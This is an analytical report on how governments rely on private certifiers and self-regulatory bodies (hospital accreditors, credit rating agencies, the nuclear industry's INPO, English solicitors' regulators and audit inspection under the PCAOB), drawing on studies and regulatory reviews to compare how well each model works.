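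### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

The re-inspections measure how well accreditors detect faults, but patients care more about whether they recover. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It used records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over who were admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six types of surgery.

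| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and each favored a different group. Hospitals with Joint Commission certificates did no better than those with certificates from other accreditors.

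This study compares two kinds of inspection, so it cannot show what would happen without any. It suggests that Medicare patients were about as safe under private certificates as under state inspection. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the faults accreditors miss cause many deaths. Either many of those faults have little effect on death rates, or neither kind of inspection affects those rates much.

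Other research is more favourable to accreditation but less convincing. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that accredited hospitals improved more between 2004 and 2008 on measures such as whether patients received recommended treatments. Four of the five authors worked for the Joint Commission. A literature review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, counted 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found benefits and five found none. Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards to hospitals that did not. Well-run hospitals probably comply more closely and have fewer deaths regardless of inspection.

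Competition among accreditors has not produced clear differences either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by DNV with those accredited by the Joint Commission on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in only one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

### Supervising the accreditor

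Until 2010 CMS could put other accreditors on probation, but it could only report the Joint Commission's failings to Congress, because the Commission's authority to accredit hospitals came directly from the 1965 Medicare statute. CMS had also cut its re-inspections from 5% of the hospitals the Commission accredited to about 1%.

After GAO's 2004 report, Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Pete Stark introduced bills to give CMS the same authority over the Commission as over other accreditors, as Relias Media's *Bill would increase CMS' authority over JCAHO* reported. Congress made the change in the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008. Since 15 July 2010 the Commission has had to apply to CMS for approval and renew it at least every six years.

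CMS has used this authority cautiously. From 2011 to 2021 it approved 53 applications from accreditors of all kinds and denied none, although another 12 were incomplete or withdrawn. Accreditors may have fixed problems during review. But the Joint Commission still accredited 83% of the hospitals with certificates in 2021, and CMS could hardly reject it without finding enough state inspectors for about 2,900 hospitals.

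In 2024 CMS proposed stricter rules for accreditors. Some accreditors had let hospitals choose "black-out" dates on which no inspector would come, or had told them about visits in advance. Others continued to accredit facilities that Medicare had expelled for poor care. The American Hospital Association, the main hospital trade group, supported making Medicare's requirements the minimum for accreditors but asked CMS to allow a limited number of black-out dates and same-day notice of visits.

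CMS published the final rule in June 2026, and it takes effect in June 2027. Accreditors must inspect without advance notice and use the wording of Medicare's requirements as their minimum standard. They may not sell a hospital a practice inspection before its first real one, or in the 12 months before a renewal (CMS, 2026). Accreditors that perform poorly must publish an improvement plan.

The rule also ends the traditional re-inspections, which CMS had suspended in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Missouri Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes Changes To Requirements for Accrediting Organizations* (2026) explains that state inspectors will instead accompany accreditors and score their work. This is cheaper, spares hospitals a second inspection, and removes the dispute over whether a fault appeared between visits. But accreditors may be more careful while someone is watching. GAO raised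 the same problem in 2004 about a trial of the Joint Commission's new inspection process, in which observers accompanied the inspectors.

The Commission has cut its own standards. In June 2025 it announced that it would remove 714 hospital requirements, after removing about 400 in 2023. The law firm Katten puts the new total at 774, down from 1,551. The new manual, in force since January 2026, separates Medicare's requirements from the Commission's additional goals, and anyone can read the standards online. AHE, an association for hospital cleaning managers, told its members that the Commission had consolidated its standards and not really reduced them.

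If AHE is right, the change mainly cuts duplication. But the Commission has long argued that its standards cover more than Medicare's, and it loses some of that advantage if accreditors converge on the legal minimum. The 2026 rule makes accreditors more consistent but gives them less reason to exceed the government's standards. They may still add their own requirements, and the Commission has made nurse staffing a national goal.

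### Credit ratings as regulatory permission

Credit ratings are letter grades that estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's originally sold them to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging borrowers instead. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued a rule on how much capital brokers must hold against possible losses. Brokers could hold less against bonds rated highly by approved agencies, which the SEC called "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Rules for money-market funds, insurers and pension funds later used ratings in similar ways.

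The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that these rules changed the agencies' business. An agency had once needed a reputation for accuracy, because investors would not pay for poor forecasts. Once regulators relied on ratings, a borrower needed one to sell bonds to regulated investors, whether or not the rating was informative. Partnoy called this benefit a regulatory licence. As evidence, he pointed out that agencies had become highly profitable even though ratings often changed only after bond prices had moved. The SEC also approved few agencies, so a more accurate newcomer could not easily take their business. In 2007 the SEC acknowledged that laws used approved agencies' ratings "to confer regulatory benefits".

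Partnoy's claim is hard to test because a good rating may lower a company's borrowing costs either by reassuring investors or by satisfying regulators. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) separates the two effects by studying the SEC's approval of a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), in February 2003. DBRS, a Canadian company, had already rated many American companies' bonds. Investors could see its ratings before and after approval, so the main change was that regulators now counted them.

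Suppose a rule treats a bond as safe if two approved agencies rate it "investment grade", the usual threshold for a low risk of default. Standard & Poor's and DBRS rate a company's bonds above that threshold, but Moody's rates them below it. When regulators approved DBRS in February 2003, the bonds went from one qualifying rating to two. Regulated investors could then hold them more cheaply, although nobody had learned anything new about the company.

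Kisgen and Strahan found that yields, the returns investors demand, moved in the direction of the DBRS rating after DBRS was approved. Each notch by which DBRS rated a company higher than the other agencies cut the company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. The effect came mainly from bonds that DBRS rated more favourably than its rivals did, and it was larger near the investment-grade threshold.

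The lopsided result fits the regulatory explanation better than the idea that SEC approval made investors trust DBRS more. An extra good rating can qualify a bond under the rules, while an extra bad one often changes nothing. If investors had come to trust DBRS more, its unfavourable ratings should have raised borrowing costs about as much as its favourable ones lowered them. The study therefore supports Partnoy's claim that regulatory permission is worth money, but it does not show that ratings contain no information.

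A borrower that pays for the rating it needs has a reason to hire the agency most likely to grant it. Banks that packaged home loans into bonds before 2008 could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006. Agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the fee arrangement was not the only cause of the downgrades.

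### What the Dodd-Frank Act removed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 deleted references to credit ratings from several federal statutes and ordered agencies to remove them from their own rules. Bank regulators instead required each bank to judge for itself whether a borrower could repay. The Act moved away from deemed status, unlike the hospital reforms, which kept the certificate and tightened supervision.

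The Act also removed the agencies' protection from certain lawsuits over ratings printed in bond documents, so the agencies refused to let borrowers print the ratings. An SEC rule required ratings in the documents for some bonds backed by loans, so sales of those bonds stalled until the SEC suspended the requirement a few days later.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the Act, rating agencies gave companies lower ratings, issued more false warnings of default, and made downgrades that gave investors less information. The threat of penalties apparently made the agencies more cautious but not more accurate.

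Ratings also remained in use. KBRA, a smaller agency, notes that a 2013 Labor Department exemption for certain pension investments still depends on SEC recognition. When the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending to companies in 2020, it at first accepted ratings only from the established agencies, according to the newsletter Open Banker. Private investors also write ratings into their own rules. California's largest public pension fund limits which agencies it accepts, and bond indexes rely on the biggest ones. Borrowers still choose and pay most agencies.

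### Why governments keep using certificates

Certificates let a government extend its oversight without paying for it. In the 2021 fiscal year, accreditors carried out more than 7,000 inspections of hospitals, hospices, clinics and other facilities, and those facilities paid the fees. State agencies give low priority to first inspections of facilities that could use an accreditor instead, so many new facilities choose accreditation to avoid a long wait. In the early 2000s, states inspected non-accredited hospitals less often than every three years, the Joint Commission's cycle. Accreditors can hire working nurses and doctors, who know current practice, but this means an inspector can also work for a hospital that the accreditor is inspecting.

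The SEC had a similar reason to use ratings in 1975, since it had no staff to judge the credit of thousands of companies. Lam's results suggest that, at least in hospitals, the savings did not obviously harm patients.

Certificates become less reliable when the party seeking one chooses and pays the certifier and nobody checks the result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a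 plant was within the limit, and their plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

Hospitals and bond issuers usually choose and pay their certifiers. Accounting firms did the same when they picked the rivals that reviewed their audits, and AI labs generally do so with outside evaluators. Hospitals and bonds differ mostly in what others can check. A state inspector can walk through the same wards a few weeks later, and a hospital that distrusts its accreditor can ask for state inspection instead. A bond rating is a forecast, so nobody can re-inspect it in that way. A rating agency's mistakes may appear only when borrowers default years later, and a single default does not prove that a rating was wrong.

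In May 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to bonds backed by loans, so that banks could no longer shop for the most generous agency. The final Act required only a study of the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. The 2026 hospital rule likewise lets hospitals keep choosing and paying their accreditors, and it replaces the independent re-inspections that revealed how often accreditors missed serious faults.

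## When a profession's body keeps its role under a state supervisor

American nuclear operators all belong to a single private inspection body that works alongside a federal regulator, so they can't switch to another the way a hospital can change accreditors or a borrower can hire a more generous rating agency. Solicitors in England and Wales also answer to one professional regulator, which a public board oversees. The nuclear body has pushed plants well beyond the legal minimum, while the solicitors' regulator has repeatedly acted too late to prevent large losses of clients' money.

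### Three Mile Island and the operators' institute

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake before correcting it, but nobody had warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

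The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected every U.S. nuclear plant when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. President Jimmy Carter's panel on the accident recommended that the industry create a body of its own, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. No statute or executive order created it, as the blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, points out.

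About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and reports to the owner in confidence. It also collects accounts of mishaps from all the plants and circulates the lessons, so a warning like the one from Davis-Besse should now reach every plant. In slides for a talk at Stanford, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, contrasted INPO's goal of "excellence" with the regulator's concern for minimum compliance.

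### What gave the institute its force

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code also had no penalties, and the firms that joined improved no faster than other firms. But nuclear operators had much stronger reasons to listen to one another.

The most direct reason was money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, all operators share the cost of a serious accident once it exceeds the ordinary insurance of the plant where it happened. *Where Have All the Safeguards Gone*, a critical report on plant ownership, records that this industry-wide cover rose from $560 million to $9.3 billion in the decades after Three Mile Island. With roughly 100 reactors in service, that came to about $90 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. Another meltdown would also have turned the public against every plant. The main study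 of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared exposure and describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

Insurers added pressure on individual companies. The utilities jointly own the firm that insures most American plants against property damage, and it considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO also gathers the chief executives once a year and shows them every plant's grade, so an executive whose plant ranks last faces peers who would have to help pay if it had an accident.

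The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close plants, which made criticism from the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), harder to ignore. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the owner's board that the company's own management was at fault, and the chairman and the president both left in 1988. If the plant had still been earning money, the directors might have resisted a private body's advice about who should run the company.

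### How the regulator came to rely on it

In a law signed in January 1983, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue rules on training plant staff. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had already begun accrediting plants' training programmes, so in 1985 the NRC published a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation instead of issuing rules. The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules and that a policy statement did not meet that requirement.

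A 1993 NRC rule requires each plant to base its training on a systematic analysis of the jobs its staff do, and the NRC accepts INPO's accreditation as a way to comply. This resembles the deemed status that Medicare gives accredited hospitals, except that the NRC also licenses each reactor operator itself. If INPO accredited a poor programme, the NRC would see the failures among licence candidates.

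Ellis presents this accreditation as a way for INPO to share the regulator's burden, but critics saw it as part of the regulator's wider withdrawal. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

### Better numbers, and a hole in a reactor

In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year because a reading had gone out of bounds. By 2000 at least half of all reactors went a full year without one of these shutdowns. Over the same period, reactors raised their output from 56% to 88% of what they could have produced by running continuously at full power. The fall in shutdowns is better evidence about safety, because each shutdown strains the equipment and tests the operators, while output mainly measures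 reliability.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Wolak and Taylor, who compare how governments and industries control risk in nuclear power and finance, name INPO's monitoring and incentives as one of several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and competition in electricity markets during the 1990s rewarded companies that kept their reactors running. Owners closed about ten reactors in that decade, including some poor performers, which raised the average performance of the rest. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with its members.

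Davis-Besse showed that the averages could hide a serious problem at one plant. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor lid found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was designed to resist corrosion, not pressure, still held the cooling water in. The leak had probably gone on for years. During that time, INPO's teams visited the plant and the NRC had inspectors based there.

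Similar cracks at other plants had also given the NRC a specific warning. In autumn 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner run the reactor until mid-February. GAO concluded that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it regarded the owner as a good performer. GAO's 2004 report, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record, urged the agency to deal with the lessons "more aggressively and comprehensively".

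High output had looked like evidence of good management, but a company could also achieve it by postponing inspections. A second inspector adds less protection when both start with the same favourable impression. After Davis-Besse, INPO published principles for a strong safety culture, under which managers should put safety ahead of production.

### English solicitors and the Clementi compromise

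Until the 2000s the Law Society both represented solicitors in England and Wales and disciplined them. Paton, in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, traces the pressure for reform to a perception that the Society had stopped regulating in the public interest and become a lobby for lawyers. The Society also handled clients' complaints badly. In 2006 the official who monitored its complaint handling fined it £250,000 for an inadequate improvement plan.

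The government had by then asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the whole system. *Professionalism under the Legal Services Act 2007* (Boon, 2010) recounts that Clementi criticised the number of complaints and the confusing procedures for dealing with them, and seriously considered replacing the professional bodies with a single regulator. His 2004 report instead proposed keeping those bodies and placing a public agency above them, because he judged that they had produced a strong and independent profession that mostly worked to high standards.

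Parliament enacted this compromise in the Legal Services Act 2007. The Act created the Legal Services Board to oversee the regulators of solicitors, barristers and several smaller legal professions. It also required those professions to separate regulation from representation. The Law Society continued to represent solicitors, while a new Solicitors Regulation Authority wrote their rules and investigated misconduct. In 2010, a separate Legal Ombudsman took over clients' complaints about poor service.

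The Board's power to approve rules was less of a change than it may seem, because the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, had previously approved changes to lawyers' conduct rules. The split was incomplete, since the SRA remained legally part of the Law Society for years. The government later considered fully separating regulators from representative bodies but dropped the plan, leaving the Board to tighten its rules on their internal governance, according to Legal Futures' *MoJ formally rules out review of legal regulation*.

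### What can be measured since 2007

There is no good before-and-after measure of the Act's effects. The Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), conducted by Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, reports rising numbers of complaints about legal services. But the Act moved complaints to a new body with different procedures, so recent totals are not comparable with the Law Society's. The review also puts the sector's contribution to the economy at more than £37 billion in 2023, but that is weak evidence of whether clients are safer.

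The clearest measured effect of reform on English lawyers predates the 2007 Act. In 1987 solicitors lost their monopoly on the legal work of buying and selling homes. Boon reports that their charges fell sharply, at least initially, even before the new licensed conveyancers began competing in earnest. Competition caused this fall, rather than closer supervision of the profession. The 2007 Act also encouraged competition by allowing non-lawyers to own law firms.

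The Act has had poor results on access to justice, one of its stated objectives. *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform* (Rose, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the House of Commons justice committee found "scant evidence" that the objective had led regulators to take active steps towards it. The best-documented figures concern money missing from law firms.

### Axiom Ince and PM Law

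When Axiom Ince, a law firm that had grown rapidly by buying others, stopped trading in October 2023, about £60 million of its clients' money was missing and about 1,400 people lost their jobs. The Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince* notes that the firm's owner had also been its compliance officer for legal practice, for finance and for money laundering. This meant nobody inside the firm could check the owner.

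The Board hired Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish law firm that the SRA does not regulate, to examine the SRA's actions. The firm found that the SRA "did not take all the steps it could or should have taken", according to Legal Futures' *SRA “should have done more” to prevent Axiom Ince, says LSB report*. In May 2025 the Board issued binding directions that gave the SRA 12 months to get better at spotting risky firms, protecting client money and dealing with owners who supervise themselves.

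PM Law, a group of 12 connected firms based in Sheffield, shut suddenly in February 2026, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) suspects a fraud of around £40 million. The SRA had investigated firms in the group in 2023 and 2025, inspected its controls against money laundering and classed it as high risk in August 2024. But the investigator who visited in 2025 did not know about the 2023 investigation, and no senior executive or board member at the SRA knew how risky the group was. Rose (2026) reports in *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* that Jenner & Block, the law firm the SRA asked to review the case, called its central finding "a failure to aggregate information". An earlier review of the collapse of another firm, SSB, reached much the same conclusion.

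By May 2026 the SRA was under three enforcement measures at once, which the Legal Services Board (2026) called exceptional in the history of legal regulation. The Board put the combined loss of client money at Axiom Ince and PM Law at about £100 million. The Berkeley Partnership, a consultancy that checked the SRA's progress, found that the SRA had largely kept the commitments in its improvement plan but had not yet shown that the changes led to better results, and the Board still could not tell whether clients were any safer.

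The Legal Services Board therefore kept its directions in place. In *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers*, it announced that it would probably add new targets and require more frequent independent checks. It also criticised the leadership of the SRA's board, but it cannot choose that board's members. It can fine the SRA up to 5% of its regulatory income, which comes largely from solicitors' fees. Its strongest powers are to take over the SRA's functions or cancel its status as a regulator, and it would then have to find someone else to supervise thousands of law firms.

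### The position in 2026

Lloyd's review, published in July 2026, concluded that the Legal Services Board had "lost its way" by pursuing too many aims and overseeing the regulators too weakly. The Board accepted its share of responsibility for the system's failure to protect consumers (Legal Services Board, 2026). In November the government accepted all of Lloyd's recommendations and promised a comprehensive review of legal regulation, but it would not commit to having a new framework ready by 2029, according to Rose's *Government backs "comprehensive review" of legal services regulation* (2026).

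The justice committee went further and suggested a single regulator, an option Clementi had rejected. It described the Board as an "underpowered" body trying to hold eight separate regulators to account. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, opposes a merger because it would break up the expertise of specialist regulators (Rose, *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*, 2026). The SRA's proposed strategy for 2027 to 2030 would have it supervise risks across whole firms and the market as well as individual solicitors (Rose, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*, 2026).

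### Why the results differed

Nuclear operators stood to lose far more from one another's failures than solicitors do. The SRA's compensation fund expects to pay about £30 million to PM Law's former clients, which is less than £200 for each of the more than 160,000 practising solicitors. Each reactor's owner might have owed about $90 million after a major accident. A solicitor in Cornwall has little reason to worry about how a firm in Sheffield handles its accounts, and would seldom be able to find out.

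INPO's task is also more manageable than the SRA's. It inspects just over 50 sites, which use similar technology, and Ellis adds that the utilities have few trade secrets and compete little with one another. The SRA oversees roughly 9,000 firms, so visiting each one every two years, as INPO does with its sites, would take about 4,500 inspections a year. The SRA has to rely more on reports and complaints, which protect clients only if somebody looks at them together.

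The two public supervisors also get their information differently. The NRC inspects the same plants as INPO and can close them, so it doesn't depend on INPO to learn about a problem. The Legal Services Board inspects only the regulators and relies largely on the SRA for information about solicitors' firms, which is the weakness Ogus identified in supervised self-regulation. It learned how the SRA had handled Axiom Ince from a review it commissioned after the money had gone.

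INPO compares well with the SRA partly because people usually judge INPO by industry averages and the SRA by its worst cases. In its worst case, the nuclear system also failed to act on warning signs. But INPO's members had improved on average by 2002, whereas the SRA could not show a comparable improvement in 2026. The reviews do not suggest that the SRA was shielding fellow solicitors. Its failures look more like those of a badly organised agency, and a single public regulator could fail in the same way.

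### What secrecy buys and what it costs

INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public. Plant staff will probably admit mistakes more readily to engineers from another plant than to an official who can fine their employer. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for some of INPO's reports on safety incidents, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. The court wanted companies to keep volunteering information to the government. AI labs that exchange reports of dangerous behaviour in their models face a similar choice between candour and disclosure.

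Because INPO's grades are confidential, people who live near a plant cannot learn its grade, and researchers cannot test whether low grades predict accidents. Confidentiality does less harm where the regulator can see the private findings. NRC inspectors read INPO's reports at the plants and compare them with their own conclusions, though they can still miss the same problems as INPO, as happened at Davis-Besse.

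Solicitors' regulation has become more open. The SRA commissioned and published the Jenner & Block review, and Rose calls this a notable break with its past handling of such failures. Because the review is public, members of Parliament and clients can see that the SRA already held the information it needed. However, the public learned this only after PM Law collapsed. Publishing concerns while a firm is still trading could drive away its clients when it might have recovered.

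### The constitutional challenge in the United States

American courts allow private bodies to help exercise government power only if a public agency supervises them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains. The brokerage Alpine Securities used this principle to challenge the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA had fined Alpine $2.3 million in 2022 and ordered its expulsion for allegedly overcharging customers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision (Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* summarises the case), and FINRA changed its rules to match. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, and in April 2026 a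 trial judge dismissed the suit, largely because the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules and reverse its penalties. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine plans to appeal and quotes a lawyer who calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best". Two appeals courts have disagreed over whether a private horse-racing authority may investigate and fine people when a federal agency can step in only afterwards, and requests for the Supreme Court to settle that dispute were pending in September 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is less exposed to such a challenge because it has no legal power to punish anyone.

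## When a state regulator replaces a profession's own inspectors

Parliament kept the solicitors' professional regulator and put a public board above it. In 2002 Congress went further with the accountants who audit American public companies, moving inspection, discipline and rule-writing from the profession to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This change is unusually well documented because the old and new inspectors both published reports, and stock prices show how investors reacted.

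### Peer review and the bill it headed off

An auditor checks a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. The company chooses and pays the auditor, so investors depend on a firm they did not hire. After a series of accounting scandals in the 1970s, Congress held hearings, and a bill proposed in June 1978 would have created a regulator much like today's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The profession offered to regulate itself instead. Its main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, required member firms that audited public companies to have another accounting firm review their work every three years.

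Reviewers read an audit firm's manuals, interviewed its staff and examined the working papers from some of its audits. They then published one of three opinions: unmodified if they had found nothing serious, modified if they had evidence that the firm had broken auditing standards, and adverse in the worst cases. Their reports also described weaknesses found throughout the firm's work.

Audit firms rarely failed their reviews. Of the 1,982 reviews from 1997 to 2007 collected in *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010), 1,918 were unmodified and only ten were adverse. Firms chose their own reviewers and could replace one they disliked. About 32% changed reviewer after an unmodified opinion, compared with 69% after a modified or adverse one. Only 26 firms were in the second group, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

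The profession also paid for the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the reviews. When the institute and the board disagreed about how much authority the board had, the institute withdrew the funding. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, an industry body inspects just enough to keep the government away, and peer review did keep it away for more than twenty years.

In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen's client Enron, an energy company, had just gone bankrupt, and Andersen soon admitted that it had shredded documents from the Enron audit. Reviewers looked at only a sample of a firm's audits, so Deloitte had endorsed Andersen's controls but not Enron's accounts. Even so, the review convinced many people that accountants could not judge one another. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act,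 which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

### Who inspects, who pays and what the public learns

The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its budget and rules.

| | Peer review | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Partners and managers from a firm that the reviewed firm chose | Full-time staff who have left their accounting firms |
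| Funding | Accounting firms and their professional body | Fees on public companies, in proportion to their market value, and on brokers |
| Frequency | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, every three years for others |
| Published findings | An overall opinion, and weaknesses in both audits and quality control | A list of deficient audits with no overall opinion |
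| Penalties | Rare | Fines and bans on auditing public companies |

The PCAOB gave up some expertise to gain independence. Peer reviewers were practising auditors who knew current methods. The accounting scholar Zoe-Vonna Palmrose called the decision to hire full-time inspectors a "very significant trade-off". The PCAOB replied that its inspectors had worked in public accounting for 12 years on average.

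Congress also limited what the PCAOB could publish. If inspectors criticise a firm's quality control (such as its systems for training staff, checking their work and accepting clients), the PCAOB publishes the criticism only if the firm has not fixed the problem within 12 months. In September 2026 the PCAOB released withheld passages from two earlier reports for this reason. The rule gives firms a strong incentive to fix problems quickly, but the public learns nothing about serious failings that firms have corrected.

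The PCAOB made limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003 and began full inspections in 2004. James Turley, who then ran Ernst & Young, told the SEC Historical Society for *Auditing the Auditors* that the first reports were "pretty ugly at all the firms".

### Clients learned less about their auditors

Companies choosing an auditor had paid attention to peer reviews. As Lennox and Pittman recount, Hilary and Lennox (2005) studied 1,001 reviews published between 1997 and 2003 and found that audit firms gained clients in the year after a clean opinion and lost them in the year after an unfavourable one.

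Lennox and Pittman looked for the same response to the 545 inspection reports that the PCAOB issued up to the end of 2007. They counted the clients each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its report. Among firms with no reported weaknesses, 21% grew and 11% shrank, compared with 32% and 34% of firms with several weaknesses. These raw figures suggest a small penalty for a bad report, but the difference was not statistically significant, before or after adjusting for each firm's size and earlier growth.

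The format of the reports probably explains why clients ignored them. Inspectors examine more audits at large firms, so they find more deficiencies there. Firms with a single public client averaged about 0.5 reported weaknesses and firms with at least 100 clients averaged 10.5, although earlier research had found that large firms do better audits. Ranking firms by these totals would have put them in almost the reverse order of quality. Lennox and Pittman also found that two parts of the old peer reviews had influenced clients, the overall opinion and the weaknesses in quality control. The PCAOB leaves both out of its published reports.

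Peer review became less useful. From 2004 it covered only audits of companies outside the PCAOB's remit, and clients took less notice of the results. Firms with a modified or adverse opinion were more likely to drop out, while the largest firms tended to stay. Lennox and Pittman concluded that the public knew less about audit firms' quality than it had before the reform.

### Audits probably improved

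Peer reviews may have been inaccurate even though clients took an interest in them. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, Gunny and Zhang (2013) compared peer reviews and PCAOB reports with signs of poor auditing in clients' accounts, such as later corrections, unusual accounting adjustments, and profits that only just met analysts' forecasts. PCAOB reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones by these measures, but Gunny and Zhang found no evidence that peer reviews did.

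Two other findings are more favourable to peer review. Casterella and colleagues (2009) found, using records from a company that insures accounting firms, that firms with unfavourable reviews tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients. The PCAOB also used the reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among firms that had already had a peer review, 12% of those inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion from it, compared with 3% of those inspected in 2005 and none after that. Inspectors then found more weaknesses at firms whose peer reviews had been poor.

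Some of the improvement in auditing came from weak firms leaving. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led small, low-quality auditors to stop auditing public companies, which by itself would have raised average quality.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that the remaining audit firms changed too. Large public companies must have their auditors check their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors reported fewer and fewer failures of these controls, while more companies with clean opinions turned out to have published materially wrong accounts. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine internal control audits more closely.

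DeFond and Lennox compared audit firms with one another and each firm with itself over time. When inspectors criticised more of a firm's internal control audits, the firm later reported more internal control failures at its clients, including clients whose accounts were wrong. It also charged higher fees, which suggests that its staff did more work. Earlier research had found little evidence that inspections improved American audits, and auditors often complain that inspectors punish reasonable differences of judgment. The PCAOB denies this, and the extra reports about companies with faulty accounts are evidence against the complaint.

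### Investors trusted accounts more

In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) tested whether investors trusted companies' accounts more under the new regime. If they did, share prices should move more when companies announce unexpected profits or losses. The researchers estimated that this price response grew by nearly 20%. For example, if an extra 10 cents of profit per share would have raised the price by $1.00 under peer review, the same news would now raise the price by almost $1.20.

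The study uses the gradual start of inspections. It compared American companies whose large auditors came under inspection in 2003 and 2004 with foreign companies that also traded on American exchanges but whose auditors were not yet subject to inspection. For small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years, it compared companies whose auditors had already been inspected with companies whose auditors were still waiting. Share prices became more responsive in both comparisons, though mainly at profitable companies.

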